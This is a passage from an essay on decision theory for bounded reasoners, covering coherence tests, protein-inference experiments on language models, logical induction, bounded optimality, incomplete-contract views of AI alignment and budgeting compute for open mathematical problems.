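It is debatable whether answers from different conversations belong to one agent. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) notes that separate calls to a model create separate contexts, and that the probability axioms alone do not require their answers to agree. This is a fair defence of each conversation, but it is less help to a company that lets many copies of a model trade on its behalf. If the copies quote different prices, a trader can buy from one and sell to another at a higher price,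 and the company bears the loss.

Coherence tests don't require anyone to know the right answers, so they can cover questions about the future or about unproved theorems. But they are easy to pass. As Li and colleagues point out, a model that assigns every label a probability of one third and every complement two thirds satisfies all their checks, even though its probabilities carry no information about the text. An auditor also has to check the probabilities against outcomes when possible.

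### Predicting a model that has to answer at once

Filbry and colleagues also measured how models perform with no time to think. They invented families of proteins and gave the model the exact probabilities governing each protein's properties, along with the results of experiments on an unknown protein from the family. The model had to work out which protein it was. The prompt contained everything needed, so any error was a failure to calculate. In one example, the evidence ruled out two of the four proteins, and Gemma 4 31B gave these probabilities.

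| Protein | Answering at once | After reasoning | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 64.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Nebulase | 35.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

After a full series of experiments, models that had to answer immediately gave the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments.

An economist can use Lipman's theory to predict such a model's choices only if the model meets his consistency condition. The economist would derive the model's impossible states from some of its choices and use them to forecast others. A model with a fixed amount of computation may meet the condition on some questions and fail it on others. Lipman's agent with limited time can fail it when an additional fact diverts the agent from a conclusion it would otherwise have reached.

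If the condition fails, no set of states reproduces the model's choices. The observer then cannot predict how new information will affect those choices by working out which states the information rules out, and has to measure the choices for each combination of facts. Filbry and colleagues did not test the condition, so how often real models violate it is unknown.

Even a model that meets the condition needs a new set of states whenever its budget changes. Gemma's uncertainty about Nebulase almost disappeared once it could reason, and Lipman's theory does not link its states without reasoning to its states with reasoning. Access to tools matters just as much. On a harder problem that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not run code, but it described a simulation and assigned a probability of 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. With a programming tool, it wrote a working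 simulation and gave 27%.

Logical induction is no better at prediction. It implies that some efficient trader could profit without limit from a model that answers within a fixed budget, but it does not predict where the model will make its next mistake. As the contract experiment suggests, the most promising way to forecast the model's choices is to calculate expected utility from its stated probabilities, though we should not expect those probabilities to be right.

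### Building an agent

No deployed AI system seems to run a logical inductor or to have goals that its designers derived from a representation theorem. Many developers train language models with a *reward model*, which tends to give higher scores to answers that people prefer. These developers borrow the idea of a utility function, but they assume a formula and fit it to data without checking that people's preferences obey any axioms.

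Defenders of logical induction make a more modest claim. Levine presents it as a mathematically precise way for an agent with limited computing power to revise its confidence while proofs are still arriving. He divides building an AI system into five stages, from defining the desired behaviour to deployment, with mathematicians contributing mainly to the early ones. Logical induction could help at the first stage by defining good reasoning under logical uncertainty before anyone knows how to build a system that reasons that way.

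The criterion is hard to use for measurement because it allows any finite run of mistakes, so no finite test can establish whether a system meets it. An engineer who has to approve a system by a deadline needs a bound on its errors after a known amount of computing. Levine's discussion of programs that cooperate after proving that the other will also lacks an explicit bound. A practical version searches only proofs up to a certain length, and two copies cooperate once that length is large enough, but finding an explicit length that suffices is one of his open problems.

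Individual coherence requirements are easier to build in. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* compares two remedies for models that undervalue merged options. One splits the merged option into its parts and adds up the model's original answers, which requires software that recognizes each wording. The other, CORE, produces a better answer in a single pass, and was more accurate by 3.6 percentage points on one model and 1.7 on another. The researchers had to choose which relation to enforce, just as a theorist must choose which impossible states to exclude.

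Designers can also judge an agent's program instead of its beliefs or individual choices, which requires neither axioms nor resistance to traders. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run would achieve a higher expected utility in the environment where the agent will work. Computing time needs no separate penalty, because a program that computes for too long acts too late, which lowers its expected utility.

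Suppose a designer expects an agent to face many boxes, each with a different digit of √2, and the agent can take $190 in cash instead of each box. Calculating first is worth $9 a box. If each calculation costs $5, the designer should install a program that calculates, and if it costs $12, one that always takes the cash. The agent does not have to decide how long to think, so it does not face the regress.

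The designer faces the regress again, having to search a vast number of programs and know how often each kind of problem will come up. Russell and Subramanian relax the search requirement by accepting a program that would match the best one if it ran on a machine faster by some constant factor. The need to know how often each kind of problem will come up is harder to relax. Bounded optimality is still the most useful of these standards for a designer, because it compares programs that exist by what they achieve on a real machine, but it helps least with problems unlike any the designer anticipated.

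### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Incomplete-contract theory deals with unanticipated problems, and some alignment researchers have used it to describe the relation between people and AI systems. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare the reward a designer specifies to a contract with gaps. A robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase in its path because the reward does not cover vases. A human worker would walk around the vase, even though her contract does not cover it either.

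They attribute the difference to the institutions that surround human contracts. Laws and social norms supply terms that the parties left out, and the worker knows roughly what those terms are. They therefore propose research on AI systems that can fill gaps in their instructions the same way. In *Law Informs Code* (2022), John Nay similarly argues that designers cannot specify good behaviour for every situation in advance and should draw on lawyers' methods for interpreting incomplete rules.

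Maskin and Tirole's objection, that parties who can forecast their payoffs need not describe the events behind them, has less force here. Their scheme relies on fines that both parties want to avoid. A designer can threaten an AI system with a fine only if training has already made the system care about it, and she can't be sure that it has. She may also be unable to forecast her own payoffs from a system that does things nobody has done before. Kreps's account suits her better, since someone who suspects that she has overlooked something should give something up to keep the power to change her instructions later.

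The analogy with contracts helps more with identifying the problem than with solving it. To fill gaps sensibly, a robot needs to know which unstated terms apply, and specifying all of that knowledge would mean writing the complete contract. Language models may learn much of it from human writing, but contract theory does not explain how to verify that they have.

### Budgets for open problems

Thinking still takes time and money, even for better models. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős results of September 2026, which concern open mathematical problems, each problem had a budget of $300 or 72 hours. Some limit is unavoidable because nobody knows beforehand whether a model can find a proof, and a search that has failed for three days may succeed on the fourth or never.

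If a proof is worth $10,000, spending $300 to search for it is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding one exceeds 3%. That chance is a probability of a logical fact, since the outcome of the search follows from the program and the problem. Savage's difficulty about the digit of π therefore applies even to a system far better at mathematics than he was. A logical inductor could assign a probability to "this search finds a proof within 72 hours", and the expected utility formula could use it, but the logical induction criterion would permit any probability on the day the budget has to be set.

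Current models are not good at managing such a budget on their own. Filbry and colleagues found that the models they inspected kept checking a correct answer for thousands of words unless interrupted. A model that overestimates its chances, as Barkan and colleagues' models did, is less likely to make the opposite error of giving up too early. If such a model believes it has a 6% chance of finding the $10,000 proof when the true chance is 2%, it will spend the $300 expecting a net gain of $300, but on average it will lose $100.
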